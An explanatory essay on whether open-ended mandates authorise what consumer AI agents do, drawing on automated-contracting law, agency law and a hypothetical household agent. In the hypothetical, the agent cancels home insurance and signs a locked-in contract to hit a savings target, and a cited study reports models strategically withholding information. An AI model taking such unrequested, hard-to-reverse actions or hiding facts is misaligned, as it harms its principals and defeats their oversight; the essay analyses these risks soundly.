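# Delegating to AI agents when the user cannot foresee what they will do

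## What an open-ended mandate is and why its results are hard to foresee

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal it is given, choosing its own steps and acting through tools and accounts. People now give these agents broad goals, such as planning a trip or spending less on bills, and access to their email, passwords and payment cards. The agents then take actions that nobody listed in advance, some of which make or end contracts or cost money. The user agreed to the goal and to letting the agent choose how to pursue it. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether that agreement covers what the agent then does.

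An open-ended mandate gives the agent a goal and lets it choose its actions. A bounded mandate limits actions, amounts, time and risk, and includes a rule for when the agent must ask the user. Most real mandates fall between the two.

### From a goal to an action

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent works in a loop. The model receives a text containing the user's goal, the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and whatever the system has stored about the user. It then generates a next step, usually a request to use a tool, such as opening a web page, searching an inbox or submitting a form. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to revise its plan if necessary and generate the next request. The loop continues until the model determines that the goal is met, it needs an answer from the user, or a check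 stops it. A sizeable task can take dozens of these turns, and few users will read them all.

While carrying out its instructions, the agent sets goals of its own. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) adopts a textbook definition of agents that includes creating goals as well as pursuing them. An agent told to lower a household's bills may set itself the sub-goal of finding a cheaper energy tariff, and then of leaving the current one.

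Some agents also decide when to start. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) calls this the activation problem and imagines an assistant that watches over a user's work, messages and health. Within a short interval, it picks up a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The warning probably comes first, unless one of the messages reports that a child is on the way to hospital. The signals alone do not determine the order, so the agent has to judge whether to act, ask, wait or keep quiet. This complicates the question of consent, because the user gave no instruction that day and the agent has only a standing permission, perhaps months old.

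Two consumer products of this sort now have a mass market. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) says that ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide can now use its agents, called Dots, which might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026) that Dots work in the apps a user connects and can sign in to websites through a password manager, and that US subscribers can let them make purchases. Meta's agent, Muse, had more than 11 million users in the US and Canada by early November, according to Ingham's *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that turns a goal into a plan, fills in forms, negotiates and keeps working after the user closes the app.

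Both companies place checks on an agent's choices before it acts on them. Before a dot buys anything, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase, for example with a fingerprint scan. However, Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that OpenAI wants agents to have more control eventually. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. A separate program, Sentinel, allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or refers it to the user. Users can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised go ahead without another request.

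### The parties and the mandate

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here usually the user. The developer is the company that builds the agent and supplies it to users. The counterparty is the person or business the agent deals with on the principal's behalf, such as a shop, an airline or an energy supplier. The agent is not currently a party in its own right. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that under European law an AI agent has no legal personality and is only a technical means of expressing someone's will. Any claim about what the agent did must therefore be made against a person or a company.

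Ferreira defines a mandate as an authorisation that states what the agent may do on the principal's behalf and that the principal can revoke. Ferreira distinguishes this from the power to switch the agent off, which belongs to whoever keeps the software running. With a consumer agent, the user can revoke the mandate and the developer can switch the agent off.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes in its definition of delegation a transfer of authority and responsibility, along with clear roles and boundaries. An open-ended mandate transfers the authority but leaves the boundaries mostly undefined.

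How much this matters depends on how much the agent does on its own. Rida distinguishes four levels of delegation. At the first, the agent fills a shopping cart or drafts a message, and the human approves it. At the second, it handles routine, low-stakes tasks, such as renewing a subscription, within limits the user has set. At the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs in the user's name, under a permission that outsiders can verify, such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y". At the fourth, it runs a chain of actions across several services. Rida proposes stricter limits as autonomy grows, including budgets, lists of approved services and a kill-switch. The difficult cases arise when a user gives an agent fourth-level freedom with few of these limits.

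### A household that wants to spend less

Suppose a household that spends $3,000 a month connects its bank, email and supplier accounts to an agent and gives it the single instruction "cut our costs by 10 percent". The agent cancels a $40-a-month subscription that nobody uses, signs a 24-month energy contract that saves $60 a month but carries a $400 exit fee, and cancels the home insurance, which costs $200 a month. Shortly afterwards, a pipe leaks and does $18,000 of damage.

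The savings come to $300 a month, the 10 percent the household asked for. If the agent had left the insurance policy alone, it would have saved only $100, a third of the target. It would then have had to find the other $200 elsewhere or report that it had failed, and the household had not mentioned failure as an option.

The energy contract saves the household $1,440 over its full term. If the household moves after four months, it has saved $240 but owes $400. It comes out ahead only if it moves in the seventh month or later. Whether the contract was a good deal therefore depends on the household's plans, which the agent may know nothing about.

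Insurers normally collect more in premiums than they pay out in claims, so an agent that looked only at average spending would usually be right that dropping a policy saves money. But people buy insurance because they could not afford a bad year, and the instruction "cut our costs" included nothing about bad years. Cancelling the insurance looks stupid in hindsight because the leak cost as much as seven and a half years of premiums. If the pipe had held, the household might have stayed pleased with its agent for a long time.

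The checks on today's products also might not have caught the mistake. OpenAI and Meta mainly name purchases, and in Meta's case emails, as acts that need approval. An agent can cancel a policy on an insurer's website without buying anything or sending an email. It might still have stopped to ask, depending on the user's settings and how the checking software classified the cancellation.

### Four sources of unforeseeability

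The household could not have predicted all this, for several reasons that have little to do with one another.

An open-ended mandate leaves out most of the steps. Suppose someone asks an agent to get the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys a plane ticket to Japan. The ticket does serve the request, in a way, and the request contained no budget and no mention of the supermarket. A longer list of prohibitions would not have solved the problem, because ruling out flights would still have allowed an overnight courier from Osaka. When people delegate to each other, shared background fills these gaps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared giving work to a dot with giving it to a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. But a chief of staff has usually spent years learning what the boss would hate. Tomašev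 and colleagues point out that even among humans, experienced people can misjudge what a less experienced colleague knows and so leave too much out of their instructions.

The ticket example is exaggerated, since a current agent would very probably order cream cheese from a nearby shop. The insurance example is a more realistic worry, because some sensible people do cancel insurance to save money. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents actually overreach.

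An agent's behaviour also varies from one run to the next. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the software around it commonly picks among them partly at random. Web pages and prices change between runs as well. Over a long task, the chance of a difference grows. If an agent takes 40 steps and has a 98 percent chance at each one of making the same choice as last time, the second run has about a 45 percent chance of matching the first throughout. Those figures are invented, and most of the divergences would be harmless. But one run might start with the mobile phone contracts and reach $300 without looking at the insurance, while another opens the renewal notice first. A good trial run is therefore evidence of what the agent tends to do, but it doesn't guarantee what the agent will do next.

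The results also depend on other people and other agents. Some businesses do not want automated customers. Resy, the restaurant booking service, says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, Axios reports, so a user who asked for a table on Friday could end up with no account. The agent may also pass parts of the job to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues use an idea from organisation theory, the zone of indifference, which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They consider this range broad for present AI systems, since a model complies unless a request triggers one of its safety filters. In a chain of agents, a slight misreading by an early agent can therefore pass to the later ones unchallenged. The household's agent might ask a second agent for the largest payments that the household could legally stop, then give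 the list to a third with instructions to cancel everything on it. Each agent would have followed its instructions without weighing the insurance against the risk of a leak.

Finally, the principal lacks the skill to judge some choices, even when shown all the details. Kolt describes a start-up founder who sets agents to do market research, build a prototype and write a pitch to investors. The results look excellent, but the founder may have no idea whether the research agent broke the terms of service of the websites it scraped, whether the prototype infringes someone's intellectual property, or whether the optimistic forecasts amount to fraudulent misrepresentation. The energy contract is a milder case, because judging a 24-month tariff requires some view of where prices are heading. Tomašev and colleagues treat ease of checking as a property of the task, which they call verifiability.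 A computer can check a mathematical proof, so it matters little who wrote it, while work that is hard to check requires either a trustworthy agent or expensive oversight. An approval prompt, meaning a request during the work for the user to permit one action, is less useful when the user cannot tell a good action from a bad one.

The harm a surprise does depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues would place stricter controls on irreversible acts, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, than on a draft. The household can restart its subscription at once and leave the energy contract for $400. It can also buy new insurance, but a new policy won't cover a leak that has already happened.

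### Permission, binding effect and loss

"Did the user authorise this?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the principal permitted the act. This is between the principal and the agent, and depends on what the instruction meant. Another is whether the act binds the principal to the counterparty, who saw the agent's order or cancellation but probably never saw the instruction. The last is who bears the loss after everyone has pursued their claims against others.

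An agent can go beyond its permission and still bind the principal. In Rida's account of European law, an act outside the mandate is generally unenforceable against the principal unless the agent had apparent authority, meaning power that the counterparty reasonably believes the agent has because of what the principal said or did. If the energy supplier can rely on that exception, the household must keep to a contract it never permitted. The household may then have a claim against the company that provided the agent, and if that claim succeeds, the developer bears the loss. Conversely, a purchase that the principal fully permitted might fail to bind, because Rida notes that an online contract also requires a proper process, including a chance to review and correct the order.

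Companies can also decide by contract who bears a loss and leave the other two questions open. Meta says that purchases Muse makes through Link, Stripe's payment service, come with free cover for damaged or lost items and a return guarantee on eligible goods. A user can return an unwanted coat under that guarantee without establishing whether the agent had permission to buy it.

Most of the money at stake for the household depends on whether the insurance cancellation bound it. If it did not, the policy was arguably still in force when the pipe leaked, and the insurer may owe the $18,000. If it did, the household has to pay for the damage or try to recover the money from the developer. Neither result settles whether the instruction "cut our costs by 10 percent" gave the agent permission to cancel.

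### Six views

Six views offer an answer to when an open-ended mandate authorises what the agent does:

1. On a view from the law of automated contracting, an agent's acts bind the user who set it to work, whether or not the user foresaw them.
2. On a view from agency law, the body of rules about people who act for others, the agent's authority ends at the principal's reasonably understood wishes.
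3. On a view from treaty practice, where a state may have to confirm what its envoy has signed, the principal must confirm a broad consent later or be able to have it reread in the light of events.
4. On a view from unconscionability, the doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract or term, courts should not enforce one-sided grants of power to an agent.
5. On a view from the ethics of consent, some open-ended mandates cannot be valid consent at all.
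6. On a view from the design of bounded mandates, developers should build the limits into the mandate before the agent starts work.

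## The view that users are bound by whatever their agent does

When the household's agent signs the energy contract, the supplier cannot see the instruction behind the order or easily find out whether anyone in the house read the terms. On the view from automated-contracting law, the supplier does not need to find out, because the order is the household's if the household chose to use the agent. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating an automated system's action as the action of a particular person.

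Several good arguments support this view. Someone has to be liable for the order, and the agent can't be, since it has no legal personality and no money. Suppliers also need to know which contracts are binding. If a contract held only when the user had foreseen it, a careful supplier would have to call every customer to check, which would undo most of the convenience of having an agent. The household could also exploit such a rule. It could keep the contract if energy prices rose after the agent signed, and get out of it if they fell by saying it had never foreseen a 24-month term. The household also chose the agent, connected the accounts and wrote the six-word instruction, while the supplier had no say in any of this.

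The same rule protects consumers when a business uses the software. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises Moffatt v Air Canada, in which the airline's chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply for a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. If the airline had won, companies could have avoided liability for promises made by their software.

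### Whose action it is

The Model Law on Automated Contracting is the fullest statement of the view. The United Nations' trade law commission adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a state enacts it. This one covers any computer system that can act without a person reviewing each action, including systems whose output varies from run to run. It applies to ending a contract as well as making one, so it covers the household's cancellations. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no human looked at it.

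Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding to whom an action is attributed, perhaps in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can defeat attribution merely by showing that the outcome was unexpected.

It is not always obvious who "uses" a consumer agent. The household gives the instruction, but the software runs on the developer's computers and follows the developer's settings. UNCITRAL wants courts to find the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively, and lists factors that may matter:

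- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action
- who gained from the action
- what kind of contract it was, and what it was for
- the customs of the trade and the parties' past practice.

The developer has considerable control over the agent, but the household put it to work, wanted the savings and uses the electricity, so the household is very likely the user here. This is so even though the household knew nothing about the agent's individual steps. The Model Law does not affect any claim the household may have against the developer.

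UNCITRAL describes attribution as linking an output to a person rather than to the system itself, and leaves the consequences, including liability, to other law. Once the energy order counts as the household's, the household is in roughly the same position as if one of its members had clicked the button. It can still argue that it made a mistake of a kind that contract law recognises, or that the supplier broke a consumer protection rule. The drafters wanted existing contract law to apply in the same way whether or not a machine was involved, and building a finding of liability into attribution would have conflicted with that aim.

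The drafters left out state of mind for a similar reason. Contract disputes often depend on what a party knew or intended, which is hard to establish when software made the deal without the party's knowledge. The drafters considered a rule that would have inferred the party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. They dropped the rule and left the matter to judges because legal systems differ so much in how they treat knowledge and intention.

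### The exception for unexpected actions

UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a party using an automated system in its trade-related activities bears the risk of the output. Article 8 softens this. It is optional, because some of those involved in the drafting thought existing law could cope and worried about interfering with it. Where a state adopts Article 8, and the parties have not agreed otherwise, the counterparty cannot rely on an action if two conditions both hold:

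1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The expectation condition depends on what the user could reasonably have expected, regardless of what the user actually expected. Relevant facts include the type of transaction, trade custom and any information the user had about the system, though the guide acknowledges that users may not understand such information. The knowledge condition protects a counterparty that dealt in good faith with what looked like an ordinary order.

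A story told by Gilbert + Tobin shows how the conditions work together. An American got a General Motors dealer's chatbot to accept one dollar for a new car. The dealer could hardly have expected the sale and the customer must have known that, so under Article 8 the customer could not rely on it. If the chatbot had instead taken 12 percent off the price without permission, the dealer would have to honour the sale, because dealers do sometimes offer such discounts and the customer would have had no reason to doubt this one.

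Gilbert + Tobin objects that reasonableness is an uncertain standard because with AI "the unexpected is to be expected". Anyone who reads the news knows that agents sometimes do strange things. If that knowledge made every strange act foreseeable, no user could meet the expectation condition. But the guide tells courts to consider the particular action at the time it happened. A dealer may expect its chatbot to go wrong somehow without expecting it to sell a car for a dollar. I think this answers the objection in extreme cases but leaves much uncertainty in less extreme ones, where most disputes would probably arise.

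### Narrower and wider exceptions in Europe

The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that drafts model laws, adopted rules for consumers' digital assistants in April 2025. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). That account includes no condition about what the trader knew. If the rule works that way, a consumer could escape a contract with a shop that had good reason to believe the order was genuine. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised the question of fairness to traders at the webinar. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the rules but worried that some were rigid enough to hold back innovation. Article 6 is meant to catch problems earlier. It requires suppliers to build in a step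 at which the consumer confirms or can object, or else to let the consumer opt out entirely.

Two of the Institute's reporters have drafted terms for contracts between businesses, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer three definitions of an unexpected outcome in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, and comment that the term has no commonly understood meaning. An outcome may be unexpected because it falls outside the purposes set in the contract, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or because it deviates from the objectives the user gave the system. The draft is dated 28 May, and the Institute has not yet approved it.

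The parties then choose what follows from an unexpected outcome. Under the simplest option, the outcome does not bind the user. Another lets the user object promptly, after which the two sides review the action and may agree to release the user. A third requires a user who wants to be released to give prompt notice, but also lets the user accept the action. The strictest keeps the user bound unless the user gives prompt notice. None of the options depends on what the counterparty knew. The notice requirement protects the counterparty in a different way, by letting it know soon whether the deal stands.

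### American law on electronic agents and errors

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that the Act's "electronic agents" are programs that people use to start or answer transactions without reviewing each one. This definition covers a warehouse's ordering system, and probably an AI agent with a payment card. Section 14 allows two such programs to make a contract with each other without human review. An American household should therefore expect to be bound by its agent's contracts.

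The Act also has a rule on errors, but it is less clear how much that rule helps. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it as letting an individual avoid a transaction their agent entered into if the individual had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. On that reading, the household could undo the energy contract if the agent never showed the household a confirmation screen.

Section 10 covers only an error that an individual makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent. The usual example is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order. To rely on the rule, the shopper must also tell the seller promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. Nobody in the household typed anything wrong on the energy supplier's website, and the agent that chose the contract was the household's own. A lawyer might argue that the household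 made its error in dealing with the developer's program, but the supplier would answer that the program was working for the household. So the rule probably does not help, and the household would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. UNCITRAL also treats the two kinds of error separately, leaving human input errors to an earlier convention and dealing with unexpected outputs in Article 8.

### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

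The ordinary law of mistake has had one major test involving automated trades, the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by computer program. A technical fault cut the exchange off from outside price data, and B2C2's program fell back on a price that its programmer had set in advance. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for some 3,093 bitcoin, or roughly 10 bitcoin each, which was around 250 times the going rate of about 0.04. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

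Quoine argued unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can undo a contract when one side is mistaken and the other knows it. Because the trades were automatic, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted, and the majority looked to B2C2's programmer. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the majority asked whether the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer acted to take advantage of that. It considered the period from when the program was written to when the contract was made, whereas the trial judge had considered only the time of writing. The majority found that the programmer lacked the necessary knowledge, according to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange*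 (2020). Quoine was therefore liable for reversing the trades.

According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the court looked to the programmer's knowledge because an algorithm generally does only what its programmer has set it to do. This describes B2C2's program well, since it always gave the same output for the same input, but it fits an AI agent badly. Neither the developer's engineers nor anyone in this household chose its price or tariff. A court looking for a programmer who knew about the other side's mistake would rarely find one, so people whose agents accepted obviously mistaken offers could usually keep the proceeds.

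A court could adapt the test by asking what the user knew when setting up the agent and while it was running. The longer period in Quoine helps here, since a user who sees absurdly good trades come in can learn of the mistake before the next one. The agent's own records would be harder to deal with. Quoine argued that the programs were legal agents whose knowledge passed to their users, and it lost because the programs had no minds of their own. But today's agents often write out their reasoning as they work. If the record of a purchase included the line "this price is clearly an error, so buy quickly", a judge might struggle to hold that nobody on the buyer's side knew of the mistake.

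Article 8 partly avoids the problem because its test also covers what a reasonable person in the counterparty's position ought to have known. A trader who saw ether selling at 250 times the market rate would surely have suspected that something was wrong. Under that test, the buyers might well have escaped the trades, unless the exchange's rules provided otherwise.

### Attribution without consent

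Treating an act as the household's does not show that the household agreed to it. Lauren Scholz, a legal scholar whom Gilbert + Tobin quotes, argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not express the outward intention that a contractual promise needs. "Cut our costs by 10 percent" is vague because it mentions neither energy nor a 24-month term.

One reply is that the household made an open offer. On this argument, which Gilbert + Tobin attributes to a writer named Oliver, anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts offers to contract on whatever terms the program proposes. The user need not know the terms, because contract law mostly judges intention by words and conduct, and people routinely bind themselves to terms they have not read. Courts would also not have to work out what a program believed or intended.

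Taken literally, though, the argument implies that the one-dollar sale should stand, because the car dealer offered to sell on whatever terms its chatbot proposed. Almost nobody would read the dealer's conduct that way, and the customer had no reason to. A sensible observer would see an offer with limits, even if they are unclear, and Article 8 allows for some of those limits.

A better reply is to admit that attribution is not consent and defend it as a way of allocating risk. The law already binds people to some acts they never permitted, for instance through apparent authority. A supplier that has done nothing wrong should not lose its contract because of an instruction it never saw. This argument is convincing for the energy contract, but it does not settle whether the agent had the household's permission. It also works best between businesses, because a company that places thousands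 of automated orders can test its system and absorb the occasional bad one, while a household insuring its only home cannot spread a loss over many orders.

Consumer protection law takes precedence over the Model Law. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds that EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on who bears the risk of an agent's unexpected acts, and has no clear rules on whether contracts made through agents are valid. For example, EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that an online order obliges them to pay, but it is unclear whether an agent can do that for them. A European Commission expert group is preparing model terms that will draw on the UN Model Law.

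### The household's three acts

Suppose the household lives somewhere that has enacted both Article 7 and Article 8, with no special consumer rule. Article 7 then attributes all three acts to the household. If its suppliers' terms treat every request from a logged-in account as the customer's own, the acts are the household's under that agreed procedure. If the suppliers have no such terms, the acts are the household's because it is the person who used the agent.

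The cancelled subscription is an easy case. A person would expect an agent told to save money to cancel a subscription nobody was using, so the household fails the expectation condition and the cancellation stands.

The household might accept the new energy tariff and object only to the $400 exit fee, since UNCITRAL notes that Article 8 can strike out a particular term and leave the rest. A household about to move would feel strongly about that fee. But switching supplier is an obvious way to cut bills, and fixed-term tariffs often have exit fees. Even if the household was reasonably surprised by the fee, the supplier had no reason to know that this customer did not expect it, so the household is bound by the whole contract, including the fee.

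The home insurance is the hard case. Many people would be astonished to learn that their agent had cancelled it, although the insurer could point out that the policy cost $200 a month and the household had asked to save $300. The household would have more trouble with the knowledge condition, because insurers routinely process cancellations from customers who have sold a house or found a cheaper policy, and this one would have looked much the same. The household would have a better case if the request had come from a program that identified itself as an AI agent, gave "reduce monthly spending" as the reason, and mentioned no new insurer. An insurer that received such a message could reasonably be expected to wonder whether the customer knew about the cancellation. Without something like that, the household probably loses its $18,000 claim against the insurer.

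Under the European Law Institute's consumer rule, as the Institute describes it, the household would have to show only that the cancellation departed from reasonable expectations, and it would have a fair chance of doing so. The draft business terms do not apply to households, but they show how much depends on the definition of "unexpected". If it means deviating from the user's objectives, the cancellation was not unexpected, because it helped the agent reach the 10 percent. If it means something the parties could not reasonably expect, the household could argue its case, as long as it gave prompt notice where the contract required it. The household might not have known to give notice, because the insurer would presumably have emailed confirmation of the cancellation to an inbox that the agent was reading for the household.

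## The view from agency law that authority ends at the principal's reasonably understood wishes

If the household had given its instruction to a human assistant who then cancelled the home insurance, few people would think the assistant had permission. The result is the same under agency law. An agent in the legal sense is someone who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control, such as a lawyer, an estate agent or an employee who buys supplies. Principals have given agents vague instructions for centuries, and judges have had to work out what those instructions allowed. On the agency-law view, an instruction to an AI agent authorises only what a reasonable helper would take the principal to want, even if the words could cover much more.

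The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, set out the American rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). American courts often follow the Restatement, although it is not a statute.

### What a broad instruction authorises

Actual authority is the power the principal gave the agent. It is express when the principal states it, as in "cancel the film subscription", and implied when the agent reasonably understands it from the task. Implied authority includes steps necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. For example, someone who agrees to sell a friend's car may advertise it and let buyers test-drive it, even if the friend mentioned neither.

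Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, an agent has authority to act only if, when deciding how to act, the agent actually and reasonably believes that the principal wants the act. If the agent knows what the principal meant by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise a court considers how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instruction, given the context, the facts the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty.

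An agent's authority depends on what it reasonably understands when it acts. An assistant who reasonably cancels a subscription in May has authority to do so, even if the household explains in June that it was saving the programmes for the summer. But authority can shrink after the instruction is given. A buyer sent out in March to find a delivery van cannot simply go ahead in April after hearing that the business has lost its only delivery contract. This could matter a great deal for an AI agent that reads its user's email, because it may have notice of hundreds of facts the user never thought to mention.

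According to a comment on section 2.02, even an agent with plenty of discretion should doubt that it covers illegal acts, acts from which the principal has nothing to gain, or steps outside the main task that have major legal effects, such as giving a lender a claim over the principal's property. A principal who wanted an act with such grave consequences would normally have said so. The more an act could harm the principal, therefore, the less the agent can rely on general instructions.

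### When an agent goes too far

An act outside the agent's actual authority may still bind the principal through apparent authority. Suppose a company forbids its purchasing manager to spend more than $10,000 on one order but does not tell its suppliers. If the manager orders $15,000 worth of parts, the company must pay, because it gave the manager a job that normally includes such orders. The supplier's belief that the manager had authority must come from something the company said or did, and the manager's own assurances would not be enough.

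Apparent authority fits some AI agents awkwardly because it requires a counterparty who believes it is dealing with someone's agent. An AI agent that signs in with its user's password looks like the user, so the counterparty may have no belief about an agent. Estoppel, a related rule in the Restatement, could fill the gap. A person who carelessly lets a counterparty believe that a transaction is that person's own can be liable for it, but only if the counterparty relied on that belief and changed its position for the worse.

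If neither rule binds the principal, the principal can still choose to approve the act, as states do with treaties their envoys have signed. Ratification gives the act the same effect as if the agent had had authority from the start. A principal can ratify by saying so, or by conduct such as knowingly keeping the goods. There are three main restrictions:

- The principal must know the material facts. A principal who suspects that something is missing and approves anyway takes the risk of what it turns out to be.
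- The principal must accept the whole transaction or none of it.
- The principal must act before a change of circumstances makes it unfair to hold the counterparty to the deal. If an agent without authority sells the principal's house and the house burns down, the principal cannot then ratify the sale and demand the price.

The timing restriction partly addresses the worry that a household would wait to see how energy prices moved before deciding whether its agent had permission.

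If the principal is not liable and does not ratify the contract, the counterparty can seek damages from the agent. Anyone who purports to make a contract for someone else implicitly promises that they have the power to do so, a promise called the implied warranty of authority. An agent who breaks it owes the counterparty its losses, including the profit it expected from the deal. An energy supplier that expected to earn $10 a month from a household would have a claim for about $240 on a 24-month contract.

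This step fails when the agent is software, because the supplier cannot sue an AI agent on the warranty. The principal has the same problem when apparent authority binds it. It could hold a human agent who exceeded their authority liable for the loss, but not an AI agent. In practice, few employees could pay back $18,000 either, but knowing they could lose their job and reputation makes them careful in advance.

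A court could try to put the developer in the agent's place, but the warranty comes from the person who purports to make the contract, and the developer would deny purporting to make one. The warranty also does not apply if the counterparty receives notice that nobody is giving it. A developer could attach that notice to every order its agents place, though suppliers might then refuse the orders.

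### Powers of attorney

The human arrangement closest to an open-ended mandate is probably the general power of attorney, a document that lets one person manage another's affairs. Even when these documents grant power to do everything the principal could do, courts have read them narrowly, especially where the agent gave property away. In *Estate of Casey v. Commissioner* (1991), a son used his mother's broadly worded power of attorney to make gifts to family members. The federal appeals court held that the general wording did not authorize gifts, so the property still counted as part of the mother's taxable estate.

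The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which more than half of the US states have adopted, applies this caution to a list of specific powers. The document must expressly authorize an agent to make a gift, change who receives the principal's life insurance or pension, create or change a trust, or pass the authority on to somebody else, and a general grant of power over everything is not enough. The Act's standard form puts these powers in a separate part, with a warning that they could greatly reduce the principal's property, and the principal has to initial each one to grant it.

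Cancelling home insurance is not on the list, and the Act's description of general authority over insurance includes terminating a policy that the principal holds. A human agent with a general power of attorney could therefore have cancelled the household's policy without any special wording. The agent would still have had a duty to follow the principal's reasonable expectations, as far as the agent knew them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. The principal would have a claim against the agent for breaching that duty.

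The Act uses a list for a few actions that are easy to abuse and hard to reverse, and relies on the agent's duties for everything else. The list would be quite easy to apply to software, but the reliance on duties is harder to copy because it works only if someone can be held to them.

### Kolt on the problems of human agents

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines how far agency law and the economics of delegation can help with AI agents. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when an agent's behaviour departs from the principal's goals and the principal cannot easily prevent it. Kolt discusses four versions of the problem, concerning information, authority, loyalty and delegation to further agents.

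The information problem is that the agent knows things the principal doesn't. A user may be unable to tell beforehand whether a general assistant is competent at a specialised task, or afterwards whether it did the task well. Human agents must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know, or should know, the principal would want. A human assistant would therefore have to mention the $400 exit fee. Kolt points out that it is unclear how to establish what an AI agent "knows", and researchers have already found models withholding information strategically.

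Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which website to use, what to sell or how to find customers. Agency law would require a human agent to infer the user's wishes reasonably and sometimes to ask. Kolt therefore sees authority as something the two parties keep working out during the job. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more often. However, each question takes some of the user's time, which delegating was usually meant to save.

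Instructions to human agents can be short largely because of the duty of loyalty. An agent must act for the principal's benefit, so the principal does not have to list every way the agent might exploit a gap. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. A more immediate concern is that profit-seeking companies build them. An AI agent might, for example, use what it learns about the household to produce personalised marketing. The household would then have given the kind of short instruction that is safe with a loyal agent, without knowing whether its agent was loyal.

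These rules are harder to follow when an agent delegates its work. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint another agent only with authority to do so, and the power of attorney statute requires an express grant of that authority. Consumer AI agents may hand work to other programs many times in one task. Few users would know this had happened, let alone have considered whether to allow it.

Principals usually respond to these problems with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these might all fail with AI agents, which work at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can fully interpret. Commissions and threats of lawsuits don't motivate software. Speed is more of a problem for a company whose agents place thousands of orders a day than for the household, which could easily have reviewed its agent's three acts. But the household might still not have learned why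 the agent chose them. Kolt concludes that governing AI agents requires new technical and legal infrastructure, including better visibility into what agents do and rules on liability.

### Software interfaces as limits on agents

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, are more optimistic in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They think it is a mistake to manage software with the incentives and penalties that work on people. They would instead use agency law as a specification, a list of harms engineers should prevent and goals they should meet. The list includes setting the agent's authority, stopping it from going rogue and dealing with what third parties know.

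Desai and Riedl argue that much of the prevention already exists in the way programs communicate. An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed set of requests that one program will accept from another. An agent using a shop's API can make only those requests, and the shop controls how its server responds to each one. Some legal scholars worry about an agent that orders a thousand pizzas, but a pizza chain could set its server to reject any order over 20 until someone phones. An employee could ignore a written rule, but a program cannot make a server accept a request it is set to refuse. Desai and Riedl consider this constraint arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents.

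The argument is strongest where businesses have built interfaces for agents, but many consumer agents use ordinary websites. Kolt describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a browser much as a person would. A website can require a password or a second confirmation, but the business may not be able to tell who provided it. An interface also limits which requests are possible, but it doesn't show which ones the principal wants. An insurer's interface has to accept genuine cancellations, so it would have accepted this one too.

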